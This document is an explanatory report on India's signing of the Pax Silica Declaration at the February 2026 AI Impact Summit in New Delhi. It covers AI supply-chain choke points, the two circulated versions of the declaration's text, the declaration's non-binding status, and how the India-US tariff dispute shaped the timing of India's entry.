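# India's signing of the Pax Silica Declaration at the February 2026 AI summit

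## What India and the United States signed, and the background

On 20 February 2026, on the sidelines of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, India signed two documents. One was the Pax Silica Declaration, a short text that governments sign to join Pax Silica, the initiative the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. The other was a bilateral addendum, the India-US Joint Statement on the AI Opportunity Partnership.

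The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom had signed the Declaration ten weeks before India, at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) records. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January. India therefore signed a text that others had already settled and that mentions no country by name. Some coverage on the day India signed nevertheless treated the Declaration as a bilateral agreement. Republic World's *India and US Sign Pax Silica Declaration at AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented it as a long-term strategic roadmap between India and the United States, and Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described the two countries as signing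 it.

Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State at the ceremony, called the Declaration "a roadmap for a shared future". News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026) carried the same remark. The phrase is ordinary ceremony language, but it describes the Declaration poorly because the text contains no US promises to India. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, calls the text non-binding, and anything specific to India and the United States is in the addendum.

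Helberg is Under Secretary of State for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment, and Pax Silica is his project. Sergio Gor, the US ambassador to India, is a close associate of President Trump. Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and speaks for the administration on AI. Ashwini Vaishnaw heads India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary and top civil servant, signed for India.

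### From ore to applications

Pax Silica treats AI as an industrial product with a supply chain that begins with mining. The layers of that chain are usually called the AI stack. The December signatories listed them roughly from the top down, starting with software applications and ending with minerals processing and energy.

Washington also uses the word "stack" more narrowly. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up exports of the "American AI stack". *India and the United States*, a brief by Raja Mohan (2026) for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, describes this stack as chips and servers, data architectures, foundation models, cybersecurity and applications. American firms sell these upper layers, but the United States is a nervous buyer of the lower ones.

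The supply chain starts with ore. Officials call a mineral critical when industry needs it and its supply is easy to disrupt. The best-known examples are rare earths, a group of 17 elements. Their fastest-growing use is in powerful permanent magnets, which are used in technologies such as AI data centres, electric cars, robots and weapons. China mines about 60% of the rare earths that go into magnets, according to *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026), a summary of work by the International Energy Agency.

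China refines more than 90% of the world's magnet rare earths, a larger share than it mines, and makes almost 95% of the magnets. Refining is also concentrated for the other minerals that the IEA tracks. The top refining country (Indonesia for nickel, China for most of the rest) held 72% of the market on average in 2025, up from 70% in 2023. For semiconductors, the agency singles out gallium, germanium, indium and antimony. Smelters recover many such minor metals as by-products of copper, zinc and lead, so a government that wants a domestic supply may first need a smelting industry, and China now has half of the world's copper smelting capacity. A refinery outside the dominant country costs 20% to 150% more to build, sometimes even more, and about 50% more to run. New mines alone do little for a country that wants to stop depending on China, because it would still have to ship the ore there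 for processing.

This gives Beijing leverage out of proportion to the value of the metal. Rare earths account for less than 1% of the value of a car, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would add 0.1% to the car's cost. But when China restricted exports of seven heavy rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers cut production or stopped it for a time. They could easily have paid more, but they had no other supplier.

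Beijing did this with export controls, which are rules that forbid companies from selling certain goods or technology abroad or require them to get a government licence first. A Chinese notice of 2024 shows how finely a government can adjust these controls. Its first clause bans exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. The second generally prohibits sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and adds stricter checks on who buys graphite and why. The first clause has stayed in force, but China suspended the second for a year in November 2025 and has now extended the suspension, though only until 27 January 2027, according to the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

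Rare earths are in the same position. In October 2025 China extended its controls to goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths or processing technology, then paused the extension for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping. On 9 November 2026 China lengthened the pause by two months, to 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters dispatch. A manufacturer planning its purchases for next spring cannot know which rules will apply. Even suspended controls affect prices. The IEA found gallium selling in Europe for about five times its price in China.

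A coercive dependency is reliance on a foreign supplier whose government could cut the supply to apply pressure. In New Delhi, Helberg called this "weaponised dependency". ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) quotes him describing allies "forced to choose between their sovereignty and their prosperity".

The next stage after minerals is making wafers and chips. Manufacturers purify quartz into polysilicon, grow it into crystals and slice these into wafers, thin discs on which a factory prints circuits before cutting them into chips. Most companies that design AI chips have no factory of their own and hire a contract manufacturer, or foundry. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at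 5.9%. These figures cover all contract chipmaking, including phone chips, so they do not measure TSMC's share of AI chips alone. But TrendForce also found that orders for AI processors had helped fill TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre lines completely. A customer TSMC turned away would find little spare capacity of that quality elsewhere.

TSMC itself depends on a single supplier. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of them. ASML's *Our products* calls the technology "unique to ASML". The company aims to build at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026, 36% more than the year before, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine*. World capacity for the most advanced chips therefore grows by a few dozen machines a year, and a chipmaker that cannot get a Dutch export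 licence has no other supplier.

Chip design is nearly as concentrated. According to Gizmodo, Nvidia's rivals hold only 10% of the market for AI graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). That figure leaves out the many processors Google designs for itself, so Nvidia dominates AI hardware as a whole less than the figure suggests.

Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to the two tightest choke points in chipmaking, were both missing from the seven signatories of December 2025.

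Assemblers then mount the chips in servers with memory and networking equipment, and rows of servers fill a data centre. Memory has lately been a bottleneck, and TrendForce reports widespread shortages. The finished data centre provides compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research group, measures compute in multiples of one Nvidia chip, the H100. By that measure, it estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), though this excludes smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

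A country without chip owners on this scale has to import chips or rent time on someone else's, and both expose it to American rules. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into tiers for buying AI chips and put India in the second, with a cap on the GPUs it could import. Raja Mohan writes that the cap hindered the training of large models in India, and he credits Trump with reversing the policy. Helberg's talk of weaponised dependency was aimed at China, but the US government had also set a limit on India's AI hardware.

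Data centres also need electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports an estimate that the world's AI chips together require more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. No foreign company can corner the supply of electricity, as one could with gallium or EUV machines. Any shortage is local and depends on whether the grid has enough capacity near the site.

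The last two layers are software. Developers train models on the compute, and other firms build applications on the models, such as coding assistants or translation services for farmers. Even OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from the big data-centre owners and other cloud companies, so a developer in Bengaluru who builds on one of their models may be relying on an American company's data centres as well as an American model. Kratsios describes such arrangements more favourably, as "AI sovereignty", in which a partner country combines US technology with its own data, languages and leading companies. That would give the partner real control over the top of the stack, but the chips underneath would still be American designs, subject to American export rules.

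### The summit where it happened

The New Delhi meeting was the fourth in a series of international AI summits, as Bhandari (2026), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, notes. The series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the subject was safety. Australia, the EU and 27 other countries, including China, signed a declaration there that AI should be safe, human-centric and trustworthy, according to Technology Decisions' *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit* (2023). Seoul hosted the second summit in May 2024 and Paris the third in February 2025. The official title changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. Pax Silica, which India joined in the same week that it hosted the summit, is not part of this series. The summits try to bring together as many governments as possible,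 including rivals, whereas Pax Silica is for suppliers and customers that its members trust.

### Earlier India-US technology agreements

India and the United States had been working together on much of this for years before Pax Silica. Their first broad framework was the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology, or iCET, which the two national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, launched in 2022 at the direction of President Biden and Prime Minister Modi. It covered fields including space, jet engines, biotechnology and telecoms. When Sullivan and Doval met in New Delhi in January 2025, the White House published a list of results, several of which overlapped with Pax Silica's agenda. The two governments had signed a memorandum on critical minerals and were pursuing cooperation on graphite, gallium and germanium. Their geological surveys were setting up a joint programme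 on rare earth deposits. The US Space Force was working with an Indian company, 3rdiTech, on a plant in India for specialised military-grade chips. Officials were also drafting a framework for investment in each other's AI industries.

Many of these items were still plans, but the White House celebrated them alongside finished work. The cap on India's GPU imports came in the same month, which suggests that a friendly framework had limited power to bind the part of the US government that writes export rules.

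In February 2025, within weeks of Trump's return to office, Trump and Modi replaced iCET with TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology). They announced it alongside COMPACT, a wider framework for defence, trade and technology. COMPACT stands for Catalyzing Opportunities for Military Partnership and Accelerated Commerce and Technology, according to the text of the addendum printed in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026). In the addendum's opening lines, the two governments tie the principles of the multilateral Pax Silica Declaration to this earlier bilateral framework.

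Relations suffered in the year between those announcements and the signing. The two governments fought over tariffs, and Trump's involvement in the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025 revived old Indian suspicions that Washington leans towards Pakistan. Raja Mohan argues that technology cooperation kept advancing slowly throughout, but if it did, that was not enough to get India into the December meeting.

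## December 2025: the Declaration and the launch without India

Officials from nine countries met in Washington on 12 December 2025 for the first Pax Silica summit, chaired by Jacob Helberg. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound used to make silicon. Seven countries signed the Declaration: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part but did not sign, according to The Korea Times' *US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration amid AI race*. Taiwan, Canada, the European Union and the OECD attended as guests.

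Press reports did not clearly distinguish attending from signing. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reported that the Dutch and Emirati representatives signed with the rest, and people in India called it a nine-nation pact from the start. But the Australian government and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology think tank, both list seven signatories. The Netherlands, home of ASML, signed only in 2026.

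The idea had come out of talks between the United States and Japan, according to the ANI news agency report *US views India as "Highly Strategic Partner"* (Bhardwaj, 2025). The summit was a meeting of senior officials. South Korea sent its second vice foreign minister, Kim Jina, who offered Korean companies' strengths in batteries, semiconductors and energy. Much of the agenda was commercial. According to the news site Decode39, it included larger production, joint responses to dumping and overcapacity, and long-term offtake arrangements, in which a customer commits in advance to buy what a mine or factory will produce. Such a commitment helps the owner of a planned refinery borrow money, because the bank can see who will pay for the output.

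### What the signatories agreed

The Declaration is about 500 words long and mildly worded. The signatories affirm, recognise, believe, encourage and seek. They come closest to a promise when they say they "intend" to strengthen cooperation and "will endeavor" to share technology.

The Declaration lists eight areas, and semiconductors are only part of one. The others are software applications and platforms, frontier foundation models (the most advanced general-purpose AI models), information networks, advanced manufacturing, transport logistics, minerals refining and processing (but not mining), and energy. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) nonetheless describes the Declaration as "seemingly focused on semiconductors", and its name suggests the same focus. The broad scope suits a country like India, which has no leading-edge chip factory but could claim a place under several other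 headings.

The signatories expect to rely mainly on companies. They want to mobilise "the immense creative and financial power of private industry", and they look to "strategic companies and firms" for solutions to supply-chain problems. Governments would add "shared efforts on investment security practices, infrastructure, and incentives". Investment security mostly means screening, in which a government reviews foreign bids for sensitive companies and can block them. The Declaration gives no figure for public funding. A refinery in Australia or India that cannot cover its costs at Chinese prices would still have to find a subsidy elsewhere, or a customer willing to pay more.

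The signatories also support a "shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors". This wording fits the US government's effort to export the American AI stack, but it would apply equally to Japanese or Indian vendors.

For a country that imports its AI chips, the most valuable part of the Declaration is the statement that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This commits them only to try. The text gives no number of chips and no timetable for export licences. It does not define a trusted partner or make clear whether a government becomes one by signing. The Biden-era cap on India's GPU imports was unwelcome, but it gave buyers a figure to plan around. The Declaration sets no cap or guaranteed minimum, so a data-centre company in Mumbai still depends on the American export rules in force when it orders.

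When the European Commission prepared to take the EU into Pax Silica, it relied on the EU-US Joint Statement of August 2025 rather than on that sentence. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports a statement in which the Commission told member governments that this earlier document guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips. The Commission also planned to ask Washington to confirm that access would come without export restrictions, which suggests it did not think the Declaration had settled the matter.

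The signatories write at more length about "non-market practices", meaning subsidies, cheap state loans and other support that lets companies keep operating at a loss. Such support can lead to overcapacity, where an industry builds far more plant than its customers need, and to dumping, where it sells the surplus abroad below cost or below the price at home. The signatories call coordination "essential to protect private investment" from both. Mineral refineries outside China, for example, already have higher costs, so a flood of cheap metal can bankrupt a new one before it finds customers. But the remedy is only "complementary actions as appropriate", so each government would choose its own tariffs or subsidies, and none would have to act because another had.

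On sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, the signatories want to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies". They did not draw up a common list of controlled goods, so American and Indian export controls remain separate. They also seek to build "trusted information networks", including telecoms systems, fibre-optic cables and data centres. They do not define "trusted". American officials have usually meant networks without Huawei or other Chinese suppliers, but another government could apply its own test.

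### Two versions of the text

Two versions of the Declaration are in circulation. NE Global printed one of them at the launch as the complete text. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the other on 13 December as the text the seven governments had signed. Most of the sentences are identical, but the wording differs in these places:

| Subject | Version circulated at launch | Version Australia published as signed |
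|---|---|---|
| President Trump | A paragraph recalling his call for "a new era of international economic diplomacy" | No mention |
| Dependencies | "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| Overcapacity | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Non-market policies | Those "of third countries" | No reference to whose they are |
| Sensitive technology | Protection from "countries or entities of concern" | Protection from "undue access, influence, or control" by anyone |
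| Enforcement | "coordinating the enforcement" of national policies | "cooperation on the enforcement" of national policies |
| Networks | "only trusted" networks | "trusted" networks |
| Incentives | "shared incentives" | "shared efforts" on incentives |

The launch version looks like a late draft. Its sentence on networks contains an error, "countries with countries or entities of concern", that an editor would normally catch before signing. Passages quoted in The Korea Times show that South Korea's foreign ministry also released the softer wording, so the changes were not an Australian edit.

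India very probably signed the softer version as well. Lithuania, like India, was not among the seven, and the Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration* has "excessive dependencies", plain "overcapacity" and no mention of Trump or countries of concern. It differs from the Australian copy in one phrase, where "enhancing investment security" replaces "cooperating on investment security". The wording could therefore vary slightly between copies, and India's could have a small variation of its own. But Washington is very unlikely to have gone back to the harsher wording for India, a government it was trying to win over. The bilateral addendum gives little help because its opening lines, in the text Kerala Kaumudi printed, refer to the Declaration's "principles" without quoting any.

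Replacing "coercive" with "excessive" changes the complaint. Calling a dependency coercive accuses a government, and after the rare earth controls of 2025 everyone at the summit would have thought of China. Calling it excessive means only that a buyer relies too much on one source, which may be a friendly one. An Indian official could fairly cite the signed sentence as a reason to rely less on Nvidia or American cloud companies. Removing "state-backed" makes less difference, because the sentence still includes "non-market practices" and "unfair dumping", which most readers will take as references to China.

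The phrase "countries or entities of concern" would have given India a different problem, because American law defines a similar phrase. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, counts China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as foreign countries of concern. India buys Russian oil and weapons. By signing the launch wording, India would have endorsed keeping sensitive technology and data networks out of Russian as well as Chinese hands, at least as Washington uses the words.

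The missing "only" also gives governments some room. If they had to build only trusted networks, they would have to turn away every supplier they do not trust. Without that word, a government can build a trusted network for its defence ministry and still buy cheap Chinese equipment for less sensitive uses. Without the paragraph on Trump, signatories did not have to invoke an American president's plan to strengthen "the prosperity of America and its allies and partners". India is not a US ally, and at the time it was in a tariff fight with Trump.

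American policy remained harder than the Declaration's wording. The State Department's own description of Pax Silica kept the aim of reducing "coercive dependencies", and Helberg used even stronger language in New Delhi in February. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that he was milder at a briefing on 17 December, where he presented Pax Silica as a cooperative agenda among its members rather than a way of penalising China. Other governments can sign the Declaration without choosing between these two accounts.

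### What non-binding means

The Declaration is not legally binding. It sets no duties that a court or an arbitrator could enforce, and it has no procedure for disputes. It creates no budget or secretariat and does not explain how a government joins or leaves. If India signed and kept buying Chinese gallium, or turned down every joint project Washington proposed, the worst it could expect under the Declaration would be a diplomatic complaint.

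The European Commission asked Washington about this before the EU joined. It then told member governments that the Declaration was "not legally binding" and would not affect the EU's regulatory autonomy or its rules on export controls and foreign investment. France was among the governments asking how Pax Silica fitted with the G7's work, and some governments feared that the United States might use it to divide the EU.

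The "non-binding" label arguably conceals how much a signatory takes on. In *Binding Without Debating* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Marco Perugini points out that a binding agreement on the same subjects would have needed the European Parliament's consent, while a non-binding one did not. He also argues that legal form is a poor guide to how hard an agreement is to leave. By July 2026 Pax Silica had a secretariat function, a proposed $250 million fund for critical minerals and a training programme with Stanford University. A government that pays into a fund and sends people on a training programme will find it hard to leave, whatever the text says about obligations.

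This is a convincing account of how such groups grow. It is less useful for understanding what India took on by signing, since none of these additions follows from the Declaration's wording and India could decline any of them. The complaint about parliaments also fits India poorly, because the cabinet there can conclude even a binding treaty without a parliamentary vote. Perugini's remark that outsiders may come to look like less reliable partners is more relevant to India, where many commentators feared exactly that in December 2025.

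Helberg wanted the Declaration to do more than its wording suggests. "It's meant to be an operational document for a new economic security consensus", he told Reuters, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. At the briefing on 17 December, he explained the consensus as the principle that economic security is national security. Governments still had to decide how to act on that principle. NE Global expected practical work to follow, with joint ventures, shared investment, and more closely aligned policies on export controls and investment screening.

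ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* found no private projects, specific incentives or mechanism for working together in the launch announcement. It added that partners had "understandably" low confidence that the United States would remain committed. Its first recommendation was that Trump make tariffs predictable again, partly by signing pending trade agreements with countries such as India. The declaration does not reduce the tariff uncertainty that makes companies hesitate to build factories for the American market.

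### The argument over India's absence

The Indian argument began the day after the summit. Jairam Ramesh, communications head of the main opposition party, Congress, attacked the government over India's absence. He said it was perhaps no surprise after the "sharp downturn" in relations between Trump and Modi, and he thought India would have benefited from joining. Daily Excelsior's *Cong takes swipe at PM* reports that he also mocked Modi for posting enthusiastically about a phone call with Trump, his "once-upon-a-time good friend", shortly before the news came out. In a longer extract of the post in Rediff, Ramesh calls Pax Silica "clearly" a counter to Pax Sinica, a peace on Chinese terms.

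The omission dismayed some commentators. Asia Times called it "a snub of the first order". Katju, a former diplomat, wrote in *India's Exclusion From Trump's Pax Silica Is a Bad Omen* that India had been "conspicuously left out" and would for now have to watch a new game from the sidelines.

Syed Akbaruddin, formerly India's permanent representative to the United Nations, thought it was a mistake either to call India's exclusion a snub or to dismiss it. In NDTV's *India's Exclusion From US' Pax Silica Club Isn't A Snub*, he argued that each country at the summit brought something the others could not easily replace, such as Dutch machines or Australian minerals. He noted that India has nearly a fifth of the world's chip design engineers, and that foreign firms cannot quickly move that expertise. But India also attracts attention as a huge market, and he wrote that "markets get courted, but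 capability nodes get seats". He wanted India to build up minerals processing and chip packaging, and to negotiate its entry once it had more to offer.

Akbaruddin did not think India could safely ignore the group in the meantime. He expected members to help one another first in a shortage, while companies from outside the group faced delays and extra paperwork under rules their governments had not helped write. The Declaration contains no such preference, but a government that signs a text about "trusted partners" presumably hopes to be treated as one. Akbaruddin worried about how officials would behave in a crisis, when the exact wording might matter little.

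Helberg's explanation resembled Akbaruddin's. According to IANS's *US says India remains 'key partner' despite not joining Pax Silica*, he said Washington had deliberately limited the first group to the "nucleus of semiconductor manufacturing" and would later extend it to areas such as critical minerals. He contrasted Pax Silica with the Minerals Security Partnership, an earlier US-led group that had concentrated on buyers of minerals. Pax Silica, he said, was for the supply side and would open channels to the companies that make and run the supply chain.

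The list of signatories only partly fits this explanation. Helberg gave Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands as examples of the nucleus, but two of the five did not sign. Australia did sign, although it makes almost no chips and its obvious contribution is minerals, which were supposed to come later. If Washington could admit Australia for its minerals in December, it could also have admitted India for its engineers. India's chip industry was also much the same in December as in February, when India joined, so a shortage of factories may have made India easier to leave out but does not explain why it was later admitted.

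Many Indians suspected that the tariff dispute had kept India out. *Pax Silica Minus India* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, presents as speculation the idea that India "probably declined" to join until Washington dealt with its tariffs, and was holding out for a better deal. It also argues that India had no cause for alarm, because nearly all of the 25 largest chip companies without their own factories have a design centre in India. Knowledge would therefore keep reaching Indian engineers whichever countries attended a summit. The paper adds that without Taiwan, India, France or Germany, the group risked being "a paper tiger".

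At the briefing on 17 December, Helberg denied any connection with the tariff dispute, calling the trade talks "a completely separate and parallel track". In Bhardwaj's account, he also rejected the idea that diplomatic friction had kept India out, and said Washington was dealing with India bilaterally instead. He described India as "a highly strategic potential partner" and said he was in touch with Delhi nearly every day. He would attend the AI Impact Summit in February, where he hoped to agree "tangible milestones", and News On AIR's *US Views India as Key Partner* (2025) reported that he expected substantial developments there.

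The two tracks were closer together than he suggested. Bloomberg Government's *India, US Discuss Trade Deal as New Delhi Awaits Tariff Relief* (2025) describes two days of trade talks that began in New Delhi on 10 December, two days before the summit. Rick Switzer, the deputy US trade representative, met India's foreign secretary and commerce secretary. India's foreign ministry spokesman said that they had discussed trade negotiations, the technology partnership and "resilient supply chains" in the same meeting. Helberg himself listed rebalancing trade and securing supply chains among the four pillars of one economic security strategy. This doesn't prove that anyone made a seat at the summit conditional on a trade deal, but it makes it hard to believe that officials kept the subjects completely separate.

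Takshashila's suggestion that India turned down a place is weaker. Ambassador Gor announced in January 2026 that Washington would invite India as a full member, as StratNews Global reported, and he is unlikely to have presented this as news if India had refused an invitation in December. The Americans probably did not ask. Indian officials may have shown little interest in being asked while the tariffs stood, in which case both accounts are partly true.

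Another explanation, besides the tariff dispute, is India's policy of what it calls strategic autonomy, which means keeping its freedom to work with rival powers and staying out of blocs that would limit it. Swain, in *Why India has no place in the ‘Pax Silica’ order*, contrasts India with the founders, some of which rely far more on American security guarantees and do not claim such autonomy. He sees Pax Silica as an effort to rebuild supply chains around a tight circle of trusted allies. His argument would be stronger if the seven had signed the launch version, which referred to countries of concern and "only trusted" networks. The text they did sign requires much less of a country that wants to keep its options open, and strategic autonomy did not stop India from signing in February.

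The United States had also launched the Minerals Security Partnership without India, in June 2022, and India joined a year later. Takshashila and Akbaruddin both cited this precedent, and Takshashila predicted that India would later join Pax Silica too, with help from chip companies that depend on their Indian engineers. India joined Pax Silica ten weeks after its launch.

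## January and February 2026: the invitation and the signing

When Sergio Gor arrived in New Delhi as US ambassador on 12 January 2026, most Indian goods faced a 50% tariff in the United States. No country faced a higher one, according to The Wire's *On Day One, New US Envoy Urges Trade Deal*. Trump imposed the first 25% through an order of 31 July 2025, as EY's *New Executive Orders modify India tariffs* (2026) explains. It was one of the "reciprocal" tariffs he hoped would shrink the US trade deficit. The second 25% took effect on 27 August. Thompson Hine's *President Trump Lowers IEEPA-Based Tariffs on India* (2026) attributes it to India's imports of Russian oil.

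India had bought much more Russian crude, at a discount, since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and its government defended the purchases as a way to control inflation. The tariff penalty fell on other industries, such as clothing, leather and chemicals. It also worked against Washington's own supply-chain policy. The law firm Morgan Lewis's briefing *US-India Trade Deal Cuts Tariffs, Eases Tensions* (2026) notes that the tariffs made India less attractive to manufacturers looking for an alternative to China.

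Pakistan was a separate grievance. India and Pakistan fought a short conflict in May 2025, and Trump has repeatedly claimed that he averted a nuclear war by threatening both countries with tariffs of 200% to 250%. India denies that anyone mediated and says that Pakistan asked for a ceasefire, which the two armies' heads of military operations agreed on directly. India has long refused outside mediation with Pakistan, so Modi could not thank Trump for the ceasefire without contradicting his own government.

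In January, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on a podcast that India had missed its chance of an early trade deal in mid-2025 because Modi was reluctant to call Trump. India's foreign ministry rejected this. Negotiators had still not agreed on farm goods, dairy and oil.

### From the invitation to the trade deal

Gor used his first speech at the embassy to announce that Washington would invite India to join Pax Silica "as a full member next month", according to the text printed in News India Times' *President Trump sends “warm wishes” to people of India* (2026). This was the speech's only concrete policy announcement. Trade talks were still unsettled, with the next call due the following day, and Gor said of the trade deal that it was "not an easy task to get this across the finish line". He gave no date for a visit by Trump.

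Qatar signed the Declaration the same day and became the eighth country to do so, according to MeriTalk. The United Arab Emirates signed later in January.

On 13 January Secretary of State Marco Rubio telephoned India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar. They discussed trade, critical minerals and nuclear energy, and Gor said they might meet in February, according to The Tribune's *Jaishankar, Rubio discussed a range of bilateral issues*. The call did not produce a trade deal, and Bloomberg covered it under the headline *Rubio, India’s Foreign Minister Hold Call as Trade Talks Drag On* (2026).

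On 2 February Trump announced on social media that he and Modi had agreed to lower the tariff from 50% to 18%. Rubio and Jaishankar met in Washington the next day, welcomed the deal and discussed how to formalise cooperation on exploring for, mining and processing critical minerals (South Asian Herald, *Rubio, Jaishankar Discuss Critical Minerals Cooperation, Welcome US-India Trade Deal*, 2026).

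Jaishankar was in Washington for the Critical Minerals Ministerial, which Rubio hosted on 4 February for 54 countries and the European Commission. According to News On AIR's *EAM Jaishankar Highlights Need for Global Cooperation on Critical Minerals* (2026), he warned there that mineral supplies were too concentrated and backed the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE), a new US-led minerals group. The United States signed 11 bilateral minerals agreements around the time of the meeting. S&P Global's *US signs 11 critical mineral frameworks, MOUs to strengthen supply chain* (2026) lists partners from Argentina to Uzbekistan, but not India.

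The two governments published the terms of their trade deal on 6 February, a framework for an interim agreement that they still had to finish and sign. Under the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), India would reduce or remove tariffs on all American industrial goods and on many farm products, including tree nuts, soybean oil and wine. The United States would charge 18% on Indian goods such as clothing, leather, plastics and some machinery. It would drop the reciprocal tariff on generic medicines, gems and aircraft parts once the two sides concluded the interim agreement.

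India also said it "intends" to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, precious metals, technology and coking coal over five years. This is best read as an ambition, because it averages $100 billion a year, and total two-way trade between the countries was $129 billion in 2024.

Several of the terms concern AI supply chains. The two countries would "significantly increase" trade in GPUs and other data-centre equipment, and India would end restrictive import licensing for American information technology. They also agreed to cooperate on export controls and investment screening, and to take "complementary actions to address non-market policies of third parties".

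That last phrase restores a reference to other countries' policies that is missing from the signed Pax Silica Declaration. India accepted the phrase in a trade document two weeks before joining Pax Silica. By February the two governments were addressing trade and supply-chain security in the same document, though Helberg described them as "completely separate" tracks.

Bhandari finds another link in the rules of origin, which determine where a product counts as made. Without them, a Chinese manufacturer could send goods through India to get the lower tariff. In the India-US statement, both sides commit to establishing such rules, while other countries' deals with Washington mention only a right to do so. Bhandari expects this commitment to strengthen India's reputation as a trustworthy partner.

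The joint statement does not mention Russian oil. Trump dealt with it in an executive order he signed the same day, *Modifying Duties to Address Threats to the United States* (White House, 2026), which ended the 25% oil penalty from 7 February. His stated reasons were that India had "committed to stop directly or indirectly importing" Russian oil, would buy American energy and had recently agreed to a ten-year defence cooperation framework. He also told the commerce secretary to monitor whether India resumed buying Russian oil. If it did, officials were to advise him on whether to restore the penalty.

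The oil commitment appears in an American order and in Trump's announcements, but not in the text India agreed to. Indian officials avoided confirming it, though India's purchases of Russian oil did fall. In January, Russia's share of India's crude imports was the lowest in more than three years, according to a Reuters report cited by The Wire.

The 18% rate did not take effect as quickly as the announcements suggested. Morgan Lewis cites a US customs notice to importers of 9 February stating that the 25% reciprocal tariff "remain[s] in effect". India Briefing's *After 10 Months of Tariff Deadlock, US and India Find Common Ground* (2026) reports that the White House revised its fact sheet on the deal the same day, changing passages on farm goods, purchases and digital taxes. When India signed the Pax Silica Declaration, its exporters had been free of the oil penalty for two weeks but were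 still waiting for the cut to 18%.

### Why India got in so quickly

Most news coverage treated the signing as part of a reconciliation over trade. Bloomberg Government called it "another sign that both sides are resetting ties after a turbulent year", and an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) made the same connection. The dates only partly support this. Gor announced the invitation three weeks before Trump announced the trade deal, while the full 50% tariff was in force and the talks were stuck, so Washington clearly did not need a deal before promising India a place.

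The US tariffs very probably affected when India agreed to join. The opposition had already mocked Modi over his friendship with Trump, and it would have been hard for him to join an American-led group while Indian exporters were paying the world's highest US tariff. The trade deal of 2 February removed that difficulty eighteen days before the ceremony. No public document made the deal or the signing conditional on the other, and Indian officials may have decided to join before the deal.

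Joining also required little of India. On 3 February, Helberg discussed the group at CSIS, a Washington think tank (*Fireside Discussion with Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, 2026). Asked whether members would have to choose between the United States and China, he said that many countries have a relationship with China and that he hoped for "a reasonable understanding" on securing supply chains. India could sign without first settling its own policy on Chinese suppliers.

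Washington's wish for a larger group fits the timing of the invitation better than trade does. In December, Helberg had described the founders as the nucleus of chip manufacturing. Qatar has no comparable chip industry, yet it signed a month later, on the day Gor made his announcement, and American officials said more countries would follow. The United States had therefore already relaxed its membership criteria when it invited India. Bhandari also sees a commercial motive, describing Pax Silica as the "front-end" of the campaign to sell American AI technology abroad before Chinese suppliers win those markets, and India is one of the largest markets still open.

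Minerals explain India's admission less well. Gor and Rubio both raised them in January, and Gor later praised India's progress in mineral processing. But Helberg said on 3 February that Pax Silica was for countries with advanced manufacturing, because manufacturers buy the minerals, and that the ministerial was for a much broader group. If minerals had been the urgent reason to admit India, a bilateral minerals agreement should have come before the signing or at the same time. The two governments did not announce one until three months later, as the Asia Society notes.

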